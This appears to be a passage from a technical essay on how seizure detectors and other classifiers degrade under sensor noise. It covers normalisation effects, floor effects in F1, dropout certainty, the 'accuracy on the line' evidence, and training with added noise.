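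The harm also depends on how soon someone notices the failure. Suppose a sensor is slowly wearing out and staff repair it only when the detector has obviously stopped working properly. If one detector's recall falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.50 over 20 weeks before anyone reacts, it misses an extra 22.5% of events on average during that time, as many as occur in 4.5 weeks. Another detector works normally until it suddenly detects nothing. If staff notice within a week, it misses about one week's events, but if they take more than about five weeks, the sudden failure does more harm than the gradual one.

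A detector that raises fewer alarms as it fails may look as if it has nothing to detect, as SeizureTransformer did when its alarms fell along with its detections. Sudden failure is therefore safer than gradual decline only if something other than the detector's own alarms reveals it. One option is to measure the sensor's noise directly and warn the operator before performance drops sharply. For Model B, a warning at 6 dB would come while the score is still above 0.90. Model A has no such warning level. Its score has already fallen to 0.90 at 15 dB, so its operator has to decide how much loss to accept.

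## A worked case: seizure detectors under electrode noise

Mohammadi and Zarei tested complete seizure detectors on long recordings at a range of noise levels. In one set of recordings, the same white noise made one detector miss most seizures and another raise a false alarm every 12 minutes.

### Four detectors and three datasets

The four detectors differ greatly in size and in how they prepare the EEG. SeizureTransformer has 44.1 million parameters, about 27,000 times as many as EEGNet. EEGWaveNet combines the votes of five small networks. EventNet predicts the centre and duration of each seizure from the raw voltages, without filtering or rescaling them. Mohammadi and Zarei trained EEGNet themselves and used published versions of the other three.

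The recordings come from Temple University Hospital (43 patients, 128 hours), Siena (14 patients, 141 hours) and CHB-MIT, a set of children's recordings (23 patients, 983 hours).

Four detectors and three datasets make 12 pairings, but only eight are valid tests. SeizureTransformer's training data included the Siena recordings, and EEGWaveNet's included CHB-MIT. CHB-MIT also contains only voltage differences between electrodes, but SeizureTransformer and EventNet need a separate voltage for each electrode. The differences aren't enough to calculate those voltages. For example, adding 10 microvolts to every electrode on the left side of the head would leave all the differences unchanged.

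| Detector | Recordings | Seizures found | Precision | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | Temple | 195 of 340 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 17 |
| EEGNet | Temple | 196 of 340 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 28 |
| EEGWaveNet | Temple | 161 of 340 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 74 |
| EventNet | Temple | 219 of 340 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 11 |
| EEGNet | Siena | 31 of 47 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 7 |
| EEGWaveNet | Siena | 36 of 47 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 140 |
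| EventNet | Siena | 26 of 47 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 7 |
| EEGNet | CHB-MIT | 151 of 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 74 |

These scores are for clean data. Mohammadi and Zarei then tested each pairing under 36 altered conditions. Seventeen imitate changes in equipment or electrode contact; 13 involve noise, mains hum or hum filters; and six are adversarial attacks, which did the most harm.

### Event-level F1 and material degradation

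The F1 in the table is calculated over whole seizures, using the counting rules from *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating seizure detectors. The rules merge seizures less than 90 seconds apart and split any that last more than five minutes, which turns the 469 annotated seizures in the Temple recordings into 340. Any overlap between an alarm and a seizure, however short, counts as a detection. An alarm up to 30 seconds before a seizure or 60 seconds after it also counts, because the exact start and end of a seizure are hard to mark.

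For example, a detector might raise five alarms on a recording that contains four seizures, with three of the alarms each overlapping a different seizure. Recall is then 3/4, precision is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67.

This method has no true negatives, so it gives no false positive rate and no AUC. The results therefore can't show whether a detector whose F1 fell could still rank seizures above background. But a detector can't score well by never reporting a seizure. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which uses a similar score to test AI agents on EEG analysis, points out that such a model gets an F1 of 0.

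Mohammadi and Zarei add up the counts over all patients before computing F1, so patients with many seizures have more influence. The organisers of the 2025 challenge, which SeizureTransformer won, instead computed F1 for each patient and averaged the results. In *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025) report testing 28 algorithms on 65 patients whose recordings had never been public. SeizureTransformer's winning F1 was only 0.32, compared with 0.62 on the Temple recordings. Because the averaging differs, the gap between these scores does not measure how much harder the challenge was.

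Of the 288 combinations of pairing and condition, 89 showed material degradation by the earlier rule (F1 drops by at least 0.02 and the paired interval excludes zero). These include 23 of the 104 combinations with noise, hum or hum filters. Mohammadi and Zarei did not correct for multiple comparisons, but if no condition had any effect, only about 2.5% of the intervals, or seven, would lie below zero by chance.

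### White noise and the untested gap

White noise at 20 dB or weaker cost no pairing more than 0.03 of F1. At 5 dB, some pairings had lost most of their F1 and others very little:

| Pairing | No added noise | 20 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer, Temple | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| EventNet, Temple | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| EEGNet, Temple | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
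| EEGNet, Siena | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| EventNet, Siena | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Mohammadi and Zarei describe the last three drops as abrupt. But they tested no levels between 20 and 5 dB, a range over which noise power increases 32-fold (10^1.5).

The later noise levels still give a lower bound on the width of EEGNet's transition on the Temple recordings. If its F1 eventually falls to 0, EEGNet has lost 56% of its F1 at 5 dB and 82% at 0 dB. It reaches 10% of its total loss above 5 dB and 90% only below 0 dB, so the transition is more than 5 dB wide. Almost all of EventNet's drop on the Siena recordings lies in the gap, so its sharpness is unknown.

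EventNet's performance drops far more on the Siena recordings than on the Temple ones at the same SNR. One possible reason is that Mohammadi and Zarei scaled the noise to the total strength of each channel. If the Siena recordings contain more slow drift, an SNR of 5 dB adds more microvolts of noise to them, which could hurt EventNet because it works directly in microvolts. Mohammadi and Zarei did not test this explanation.

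### How contact noise shrinks a seizure

The contact noise imitates a drying or unstable electrode. Mohammadi and Zarei generated random noise, kept mainly the frequencies below 1 Hz and scaled it to a peak of 50, 100 or 200 microvolts. Scalp EEG usually stays within ±100 microvolts, according to *Analysis of a Low-Cost EEG Monitoring System and Dry Electrodes*. The noise is usually well below its peak. In a nine-minute recording, the average length in the Temple set, noise this slow with a peak of 200 microvolts has a standard deviation of roughly 60 microvolts.

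SeizureTransformer processes the noisy recording in four steps:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of each channel over the whole recording. The noise is independent of the EEG, so their variances add up, and the result is √(σₛ² + σₙ²), where σₛ is the standard deviation of the EEG and σₙ that of the noise.
2. It divides the channel by this number. On a clean recording, it would have divided by σₛ alone.
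3. It filters out the lowest frequencies. This removes much of the noise, but the EEG stays as small as the division made it.
4. The network receives a seizure much smaller than those in its training data, and its output rarely reaches the threshold of 0.8.

Compared with a clean recording, the EEG has shrunk by the factor

g = (1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)^(−1/2)

If the EEG has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts and the noise has one of 60, the noise variance is 9 times the EEG variance and g = 10^(−1/2) = 0.32. A 100-microvolt seizure wave then has the same amplitude at the network's input as a 32-microvolt wave in a clean recording.

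Mohammadi and Zarei measured this factor in 12 Temple recordings. The table gives the median beside the results for all 43 patients:

| Peak noise | SeizureTransformer: g | Recall | False alarms per day | EEGNet: g | Recall | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.57 | 16.7 | 1 | 0.58 | 28.0 |
| 50 µV | 0.74 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| 100 µV | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
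| 200 µV | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

At the highest noise level, both detectors raise about 4% as many false alarms as they do on clean data. False alarms and detections disappear together because the detectors' outputs shrink, and both need an output above the threshold.

The two detectors also lose similar amounts of recall when their EEG amplitude shrinks by similar factors. At factors of 0.27 and 0.28, SeizureTransformer loses 0.52 and EEGNet loses 0.50. At about 0.5, the losses differ more, at 0.38 for SeizureTransformer and 0.27 for EEGNet.

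Slow noise also harmed two detectors that do not rescale their input, so shrinkage is not the only way it does harm. EventNet's recall fell from 0.64 to 0.24 at 200 microvolts. EEGWaveNet kept its recall but raised 63% more false alarms.

The rule for material degradation misses the early part of this failure. At 50 microvolts of noise, SeizureTransformer finds about 60 fewer seizures than on clean data. But it also raises so few false alarms that its precision rises from 0.69 to 0.91. As a result, F1 falls by only 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

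### Would a different normalisation help?

Mohammadi and Zarei suggest filtering the signal before normalising it, but this helps only if the filter removes the noise. EEGNet filters first and still loses more recall than SeizureTransformer. Its filter passes frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz, and more than half of the contact noise's power lies above 0.5 Hz. EEGNet also uses differences between electrodes, in which independent noise adds up while shared brain activity cancels out.

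Another suggestion is to replace the standard deviation with a measure that brief extremes barely affect, such as the median absolute deviation. This should work against an occasional movement artefact, but contact noise that lasts the whole recording would still inflate the divisor, because it makes the typical deviation larger too.

Detectors could also normalise each short window separately, which would confine the damage to the noisy windows. But a large seizure and quiet background would then reach the network at the same amplitude. Mohammadi and Zarei did not test any of these changes, and most of them would require retraining the detector.

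### Silent failures and floods of false alarms

White noise at 5 dB made two detectors fail in opposite ways on the Siena recordings:

| | EEGNet, clean | EEGNet, 5 dB | EventNet, clean | EventNet, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures found, of 47 | 31 | 6 | 26 | 31 |
| False alarms per day | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 117 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

EEGNet's failure is hard to notice, because its false alarms decrease along with its detections. EventNet's false alarms increase so much that staff would notice and probably switch the detector off. Impulses in 1% of samples had a similar effect, raising EventNet's false alarms to 100 a day.

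EventNet detected five more seizures with noise than without, but chance could account for most of them. If the scoring window around a seizure lasts two and a half minutes and 117 brief alarms occur at random times each day, each window has about an 18% chance of containing at least one alarm. EventNet missed 21 seizures on clean data, so random alarms would overlap about four of those.

Silent failure can also make the remaining alarms late. With contact noise of 200 microvolts, EEGNet found only 10 seizures in the Temple recordings, and its median delay after seizure onset rose from 13 to 37 seconds. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency called status epilepticus once it has lasted five minutes, so the extra 24 seconds is a noticeable part of the time available before then. The two medians are only roughly comparable, because those 10 seizures may be ones that EEGNet would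 have found late anyway.

Checking the electrodes separately could reveal poor contact even when the detector raises no alarms. *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit* recommends an impedance below 10 kilohms on every electrode before monitoring begins. Staff or the equipment would have to repeat the measurement during the recording to catch an electrode that dries out later.

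### Certainty that rises as detection fails

A detector could also warn its operator if it became less certain as its input got worse. Mohammadi and Zarei measured certainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Leaving it on during testing makes the network's output vary slightly from run to run. They ran each recording five times and, for every moment, calculated the share φ of runs with an output of at least 0.8. Certainty is

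c = |2φ − 1|

It is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.6 if one disagrees and 0.2 if two do.

Only SeizureTransformer and EEGNet contain dropout, so the results cover four pairings, with 53 material degradations. Certainty fell in 13 of these, rose in 23 and did not change significantly in 17. It rose in all 18 degradations caused by contact noise, white noise, impulses or hum. Twelve of the 13 falls in certainty came from changes in filtering, sampling rate or digital resolution, and the other came from lost electrodes.

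Certainty rises because of how c is defined. When noise pushes nearly every output below 0.8, all five runs give the same result, no seizure, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have a certainty of exactly 1. EEGNet came close to this on the Temple recordings, where contact noise of 200 microvolts cut its recall to 0.03 and raised its average certainty from 0.996 to 0.999. Most of any recording is background on which the runs give the same result anyway, so even a large shift in certainty during seizures would barely change this average.

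Dropout can identify errors in other settings. In *DRU-Mixer* (2026), which detects the brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures, uncertainty from dropout distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of about 0.89 on an ordinary test set. But in *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection from sound, certainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and keeping only the most certain half of the answers lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

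Results under noise also depend on the model. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) added noise to heart sounds and compared dropout with an ensemble of separately trained networks. At every noise type and strength, the ensemble gave better-calibrated probabilities for one murmur detector and dropout did for the other. An operator who wants to use a detector's certainty as a warning therefore has to test it on that detector, with the kinds of noise likely to occur in use.

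### The floor effect in a weak detector

If a detector's F1 is already low on clean recordings, noise can't lower it much. EEGNet on the CHB-MIT recordings is an extreme case, since its F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.11 with contact noise of 200 microvolts. It found 80 seizures instead of 151, but its false alarms fell from 74 to 27 a day. Its precision on clean recordings was so low that the drop in false alarms raised F1 more than the 71 additional missed seizures lowered it.

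This pairing does not degrade materially at any of the three levels of contact noise or in any of the 13 conditions with noise, hum or hum filters. A table of F1 losses would therefore rank it among the most robust. The floor effect also makes it harder to predict robustness from the clean score.

Mohammadi and Zarei therefore report the change in recall and the ratio of false alarms alongside F1. For this pairing, the failure is clear from recall, which fell from 0.76 to 0.40.

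### Limits of the test

Mohammadi and Zarei simulated all of the noise and added contact noise to every electrode at once. Real contact problems often affect only some electrodes. In *Multi-Center Evaluation of Gel-Based and Dry Multipin EEG Caps*, an average of 98% to 99% of channels were usable with gel, and 89% or 72% with dry electrodes, depending on the layout. A detector that can rely on its remaining good channels may exceed the recall of 0.06.

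The Siena set has only 14 patients and 47 seizures, so its results are imprecise. EventNet's loss of 0.38 at 5 dB, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.56. This estimate is precise enough to establish a large loss, but not to compare its size closely with another detector's. The certainty results use only the first ten patients in each dataset, who are not typical. On clean recordings, SeizureTransformer's F1 is 0.38 for the ten Temple patients and 0.62 for all 43.

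The test also used only one trained copy of each detector, so the effect of the training seed is unknown. On the Temple recordings, white noise at 5 dB lowered F1 by 0.32 for EEGNet and 0.05 for SeizureTransformer, but EEGNet trained with a different seed might have lost much less or much more.

EEGNet is small enough to check by testing retrained copies. All 37 runs on the Temple recordings, one clean and 36 altered, took about 11 hours of computing time. Testing five retrained copies would take about 57 hours, about a tenth of the 590 hours the whole study used.

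## Why models with equal clean scores differ under noise

EEGNet and SeizureTransformer have similar F1 scores on the clean Temple recordings, yet white noise at 5 dB costs EEGNet about six times as much. A short argument explains why this can happen:

1. A clean test measures a model only on clean inputs.
2. Many different models do about equally well on those inputs.
3. These models rely on different features of the input, and noise damages some features more than others.
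4. So the clean score does not determine the degradation curve.

The claim about clean tests is nearly true by definition, although most field recordings contain a few poor stretches. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, which differed only in their random seeds, are good evidence that many models fit clean data equally well. The claim about features needs the most support.

A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the class, such as the signal's strength in one frequency band. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why ordinary training can produce classifiers that rely on unreliable features, such as the background of a photograph, even when the task is easy. A feature that is a real sign of the class can also be too faint to survive much noise.

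A clean score that hardly varies between seeds does not guarantee that the models are robust to noise. If every training run learns to rely on the same fragile feature, all the models will have the same clean score and will all fail when noise corrupts that feature.

### A fragile feature and a robust one

Suppose that a classifier has to tell faulty machines from healthy ones, which are equally common, using two measurements. One is a faint, fast ripple, which averages +1 for faulty machines and −1 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The other is a strong, slow vibration, which averages +10 and −10 with a standard deviation of 5. Both are normally distributed and independent, and sensor noise adds a standard deviation of σ to each. A classifier that uses only one of them and puts its threshold at zero has an accuracy of

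ripple: Φ(1 / √(0.4² + σ²))

slow vibration: Φ(10 / √(5² + σ²))

A third classifier uses both measurements. On clean data, the best weight for each is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 6.25 for the ripple and 0.4 for the slow vibration.

| σ | Ripple only | Slow vibration only | Both, weighted for clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 82.3% | 97.5% | 92.7% |
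| 2 | 68.8% | 96.8% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 92.1% | 62.8% |

Anyone choosing by clean accuracy would pick the combination, which at σ = 2 makes nearly seven times as many errors as a classifier using the slow vibration alone. The large weight on the ripple suits clean data but also multiplies the noise. Repeating the training would not reveal the problem, because every successful run would reach nearly the same weights.

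### Nine networks for reading Tamil handwriting

Real networks can differ even more than this. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) took nine image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them with the same settings to recognise 156 Tamil characters. They divided 90,950 images into five parts and trained five copies of each network, testing each copy on the part it had not seen. The table shows mean accuracy on clean images, under Gaussian noise with σ = 30 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), and under blur and reduced contrast, each averaged over five severities.

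| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 42.0% | 61.5% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 58.5% | 96.8% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 48.1% | 79.4% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 65.9% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 81.1% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 41.2% | 80.9% |
| VGG-16 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 22.9% | 77.2% |
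| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% | 43.1% | 76.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% | 43.8% | 75.6% |

MnasNet's accuracy averages 0.8% over five noise levels from σ = 10 to σ = 60, close to the 0.6% expected from guessing. Mild noise may be enough to cause most of this loss, since an average that low means accuracy at σ = 10 cannot have been much above 4%. The loss could not have been predicted from the spread in clean accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across the five copies.

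The rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under this noise is only 0.13. SqueezeNet has the lowest clean accuracy but beats five networks under noise, though it leads one of them, GoogLeNet, by only 0.2 points.

Networks that were robust to noise were not always robust to other kinds of image degradation. ConvNeXt performed best under Gaussian noise but worst under reduced contrast and seventh under blur, where ShuffleNet came second. We would expect such reversals if the networks rely on different features, since blur removes fine detail and leaves large shapes intact, but Preethi and colleagues did not examine which features the networks use. Each network also started from its own pretrained weights, so the differences may come from the pretraining as well as the design.

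### Sensor-dropout in an event detector

All four detectors were nearly perfect on clean data. Kurosawa tried to find out why CEPHALON could still detect events at noise levels where the two convolutional networks were close to guessing.

Kurosawa trained all four with sensor-dropout to keep them from depending on any single sensor. For each training window, this method sets each of the eight input channels to zero with a probability of 0.2 but always keeps at least one, so about five windows in six lack at least one channel.

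CEPHALON also has eight parallel branches and three output stages that do the same job. Kurosawa ran two ablations, which are tests that remove one component to measure its effect. One used only a single branch and a single output stage during testing, and the other retrained CEPHALON without sensor-dropout.

| Detector | AUC at 0 dB | AUC at −5 dB |
|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON, one branch and one output stage | 0.96 | 0.853 |
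| CEPHALON, trained without sensor-dropout | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Transformer | 0.89 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional network | 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.82 | 0.502 |

Removing sensor-dropout from the training lowered CEPHALON's score by 0.30 at −5 dB, and removing the duplicate parts lowered it by 0.05, so the training mattered more than the redundancy. This doesn't show that training matters more than architecture as a whole, because the convolutional networks had the same sensor-dropout and were still close to guessing, about 0.39 below CEPHALON. Kurosawa accepts that the training must interact with the rest of CEPHALON's design. Without results for the other detectors trained without sensor-dropout, we can't tell how much it helped them, if at all.

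The redundancy test is also weaker than it looks. Kurosawa trained CEPHALON with random branches and output stages missing, and switched off the duplicate parts only after training. The simpler networks have no such parts, so they weren't trained this way. A version of CEPHALON built with one branch from the start might score much lower than 0.853, or just as high. Kurosawa also reports no repeated training runs, so some of the 0.30 may be due to the training seed.

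Kurosawa suggests that noise degrades a detector less when the detector can't rely on one channel. This can't be the whole explanation, because the temporal convolutional network performed best with missing sensors and worst with noise. With four of the eight channels removed, its AUC was 0.993, compared with CEPHALON's 0.982. With seven removed, its AUC was 0.750 and CEPHALON's was 0.586.

CEPHALON's performance may also decline slowly because Kurosawa scaled the noise to each window separately, which can leave loudness as a clue to the class, as in the earlier seizure example. In the fibre recordings, earthquake windows differ from quiet ones mainly in loudness, and CEPHALON's AUC rose from 0.893 at −5 dB to 0.907 at −10 dB even though the noise power tripled. The small rise means little with 150 test windows, but a detector that relied on the shape of an earthquake should have got worse.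 CEPHALON's advantage persisted under pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, but Kurosawa does not report a test with the same noise strength in every window. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain on a real cable.

### The evidence that better models stay better

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for many changes of data, models with better clean scores nearly always did better on the changed data too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on changed data. The points usually lay close to a straight line. Longer training or more data moved a model along the line but not off it.

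| Changed test data | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of ImageNet | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs from later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 with white Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

This is the strongest objection to the argument about hidden brittleness, and white noise happens to be one of its main exceptions. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory that accounts for both. Suppose that two classes are normally distributed around the means μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

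Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

If a change in the data multiplies the means by α and the standard deviation by γ, the number inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, whatever its weights:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Noisy accuracy plotted against clean accuracy gives a straight line if both axes show Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy, as in Miller and colleagues' plots. With α/γ = 0.7, a clean accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5% under noise, and one of 99% falls to 94.8%. The means may also move in a random direction, but in high-dimensional data that direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so the movement has little effect.

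The theory requires the same spread in every direction, or at least noise that raises every variance by the same factor. White noise does not do this when the features have different spreads. In the machine example, noise with σ = 1 multiplies the ripple's variance by seven but raises the slow vibration's by only 4%. If the noise instead doubled both variances, the three classifiers would stay in the same order as on clean data, with accuracies of 96.1% (ripple), 92.1% (slow vibration) and 98.8% (both).

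Miller and colleagues tested this idea by giving the noise the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Amplifier noise is closer to the case where the linear fit is poor, since it is nearly white while EEG and vibration signals have most of their power in a few frequency bands. Interference that resembles the signal, such as vibration from a neighbouring machine, may be closer to the case where the fit is good. The theory is incomplete, since Miller and colleagues do not explain why every corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on the corresponding CIFAR-10 set.

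Models can also depart from the line without artificial noise. Using the Camelyon17 set of breast tissue images, Miller and colleagues tested models on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it.

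### Wrong labels and pooled test sets

Errors in the training labels can even reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "noisy data" to mean wrong labels, not noisy sensors. In one experiment, more than 400 networks were trained on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the class. When half the labels were random and the networks had memorised them all, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on new data. The trend was positive, as usual, when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when some labels were wrong but the networks had not memorised them all.

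To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use something unusual about that example, often in features unrelated to the class. It gives each of these features a little weight. The weights do no harm while the features stay as they were in training, but if many of them shift at once, the small effects add up. More training data can make this worse, because at the same error rate there are more wrong labels to memorise.

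Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, but their proof requires the irrelevant features to shift by a non-zero amount on average. That could describe a sensor with a constant bias, but not white noise, which averages zero. Unnecessary weights let in more white noise too, but the proof doesn't cover that case. Their work is therefore a good reason to be careful with datasets with doubtful labels, such as seizure recordings on which experts disagree, but it is not direct evidence about noisy sensors.

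Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show the positive trend because they leave out the changes that would harm models relying on misleading features. If so, the trend may reflect the choice of test data more than the models.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling different kinds of test example can also create the trend. Their program, OODSelect, searches the changed data for groups of examples on which the trend does not hold. Such a search will probably find some in any large dataset, so the groups are informative only if they make sense. Some do make sense. For example, chest X-ray models that were better overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions or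 an enlarged central chest cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. A noise sweep that pools all patients could hide a similar reversal.

### Choosing between near-equal models

Miller and colleagues' result and the Tamil handwriting result are compatible, because a strong correlation across very different models can be useless for choosing between similar ones. Suppose that the rule with a slope of 0.7 holds on average, but that individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2 (on the Φ⁻¹ scale). The clean score is then a very good guide when the models are far apart:

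| Clean accuracies of two models | Chance that the better one on clean data is also better under noise |
|---|---|
| 80% and 98% | 99.9% |
| 97% and 98% | 67% |

The correlation also weakens when the models' clean scores are closer together. R² is 0.82 among models whose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on this scale, but only 0.03 among models whose clean scores are spread evenly between 97% and 98%, even though the line and the scatter around it are the same.

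Developers usually face the second situation, since they have already rejected the models with poor clean scores. Under white noise, the scatter may also be much larger than in this example. Clean accuracy is still useful as a first filter, because a model that can't recognise clean inputs is unlikely to recognise noisy ones.

A harder clean test could separate some of the models that now look equal. Kurosawa's detectors are so close to a perfect AUC that differences between them are hard to see. But this doesn't explain the Tamil results. There, the copies of most networks varied so little that a one-point gap in clean accuracy is meaningful, yet those gaps didn't predict how the networks ranked under noise.

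### Training with added noise

The most direct remedy is to add noise to the training data. For a linear classifier trained by least squares, the effect has an exact formula. Let t be the target (+1 or −1), w the weights, x the clean input, and n white noise with standard deviation τ. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

(t − w·x)² + τ²‖w‖²

The first term is the error without noise. The second is a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularisation, which Miller and colleagues found effective against white noise in their theoretical setting. An input's distance from the decision boundary is the size of the output divided by ‖w‖. If training can reach nearly the same outputs with smaller weights, the inputs are further from the boundary, and it takes more noise to push them across.

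In the machine example, training noise changes the best weight for each measurement from mean/variance to mean/(variance + τ²). With τ = 2, the weight falls from 6.25 to 0.24 for the ripple but only from 0.40 to 0.34 for the slow vibration. The distance from the boundary to the average machine of either class therefore grows from 1.6 to 8.8.

| σ in the test | Weighted for clean data | Trained with noise, τ = 2 |
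|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 91.2% |

Clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points because the classifier now makes little use of a measurement that is excellent when the sensor is quiet. A different robustness method, by Yang and colleagues, also lowered clean accuracy by up to a point compared with an ordinary ResNet-18.

As τ grows, the two weights approach the same ratio as the means, 1 to 10. The classifier then chooses the class whose average is nearer to the input. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive the same rule for very wide neural networks trained on extremely noisy inputs. The rule is crude, but their networks still classified about 70% or more of clean images correctly after training on images in which random values had replaced 80% of the pixels.

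Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, measured how training on corrupted images helps and harms an ordinary network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) or blur to anywhere from none to all of the training images. They trained ten networks for each setting, so a single lucky seed can't explain the results.

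Networks trained only on clean images were about 25% accurate when salt-and-pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels. Adding the noise to 10% to 20% of the training images raised that accuracy to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to no lower than about 91%. The drop was probably this small because most of the training images were still clean.

Other kinds of damage lowered clean accuracy more. The drop grew with the share of training images that had strong Gaussian noise, and it was much larger with strong blur. On the most heavily blurred test images, accuracy rose from about 20% to just over 80%, well short of the 90% that networks reached with milder blur. The heavy blur had probably destroyed some of the information in those images.

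### Noise that was missing from training

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on the kind of damage in its own training data, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to other kinds. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on one kind of distortion at a time, using 16 categories of object. Each network far outperformed people on its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people.

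Training on many kinds of distortion did not prepare networks for a kind of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion in their set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions it had seen, but accuracy on the one left out was only 11% to 14%. Guessing gives 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%. The uniform-noise images were also grey and low in contrast, which may have made them harder to classify, but the training data included low contrast as a separate distortion.

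Later results are more mixed on whether tolerance of one kind of noise predicts tolerance of another. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one of ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise helped against the other two. Patch Gaussian, a 2019 method that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their own, adds noise to random patches of an image and improves robustness to a range of corruptions without lowering clean accuracy. Sensor-dropout helped CEPHALON against white noise, although its training data had missing channels but no added noise. However, ConvNeXt averaged 97.3% under Gaussian noise in the Tamil test but only 22.9% under impulse noise.

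The machine example shows that training with noise can even do harm. Suppose the sensor develops a slow drift that adds error with a standard deviation of 10 to the slow vibration but doesn't affect the ripple. The classifier weighted for clean data still has an accuracy of 97.7% because it uses the ripple. The classifier trained with white noise falls to 83% because it learned to rely on the slow vibration.

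A sweep that uses the training noise therefore overstates how well the model would handle other kinds of noise, though it is the right test if the sensor will produce exactly that noise. In a white-noise sweep, the noise-trained classifier is still 97.3% accurate at σ = 2, and an operator could not tell from its curve that drift is a risk. Testers should state which kinds of noise the training data contained and test with at least one realistic kind that it did not.

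## From the noise sweep to real sensing conditions

A degradation curve does not show how often each noise level occurs in use. In Mohammadi and Zarei's test, EEGNet's F1 fell sharply at 5 dB. That matters in a ward where electrodes reach 5 dB every night, but if they never fell below 20 dB, the loss would be about 0.02.

### Operating range and margin

An operator can find out which part of the curve applies by logging the noise of the sensor in use for several weeks, for example by estimating it every minute from frequencies that the signal doesn't occupy. The log gives the share of time at each noise level. The operator can then mark the operating range on the curve, from the lowest level to one that the noise exceeds only rarely, such as 1% of the time.

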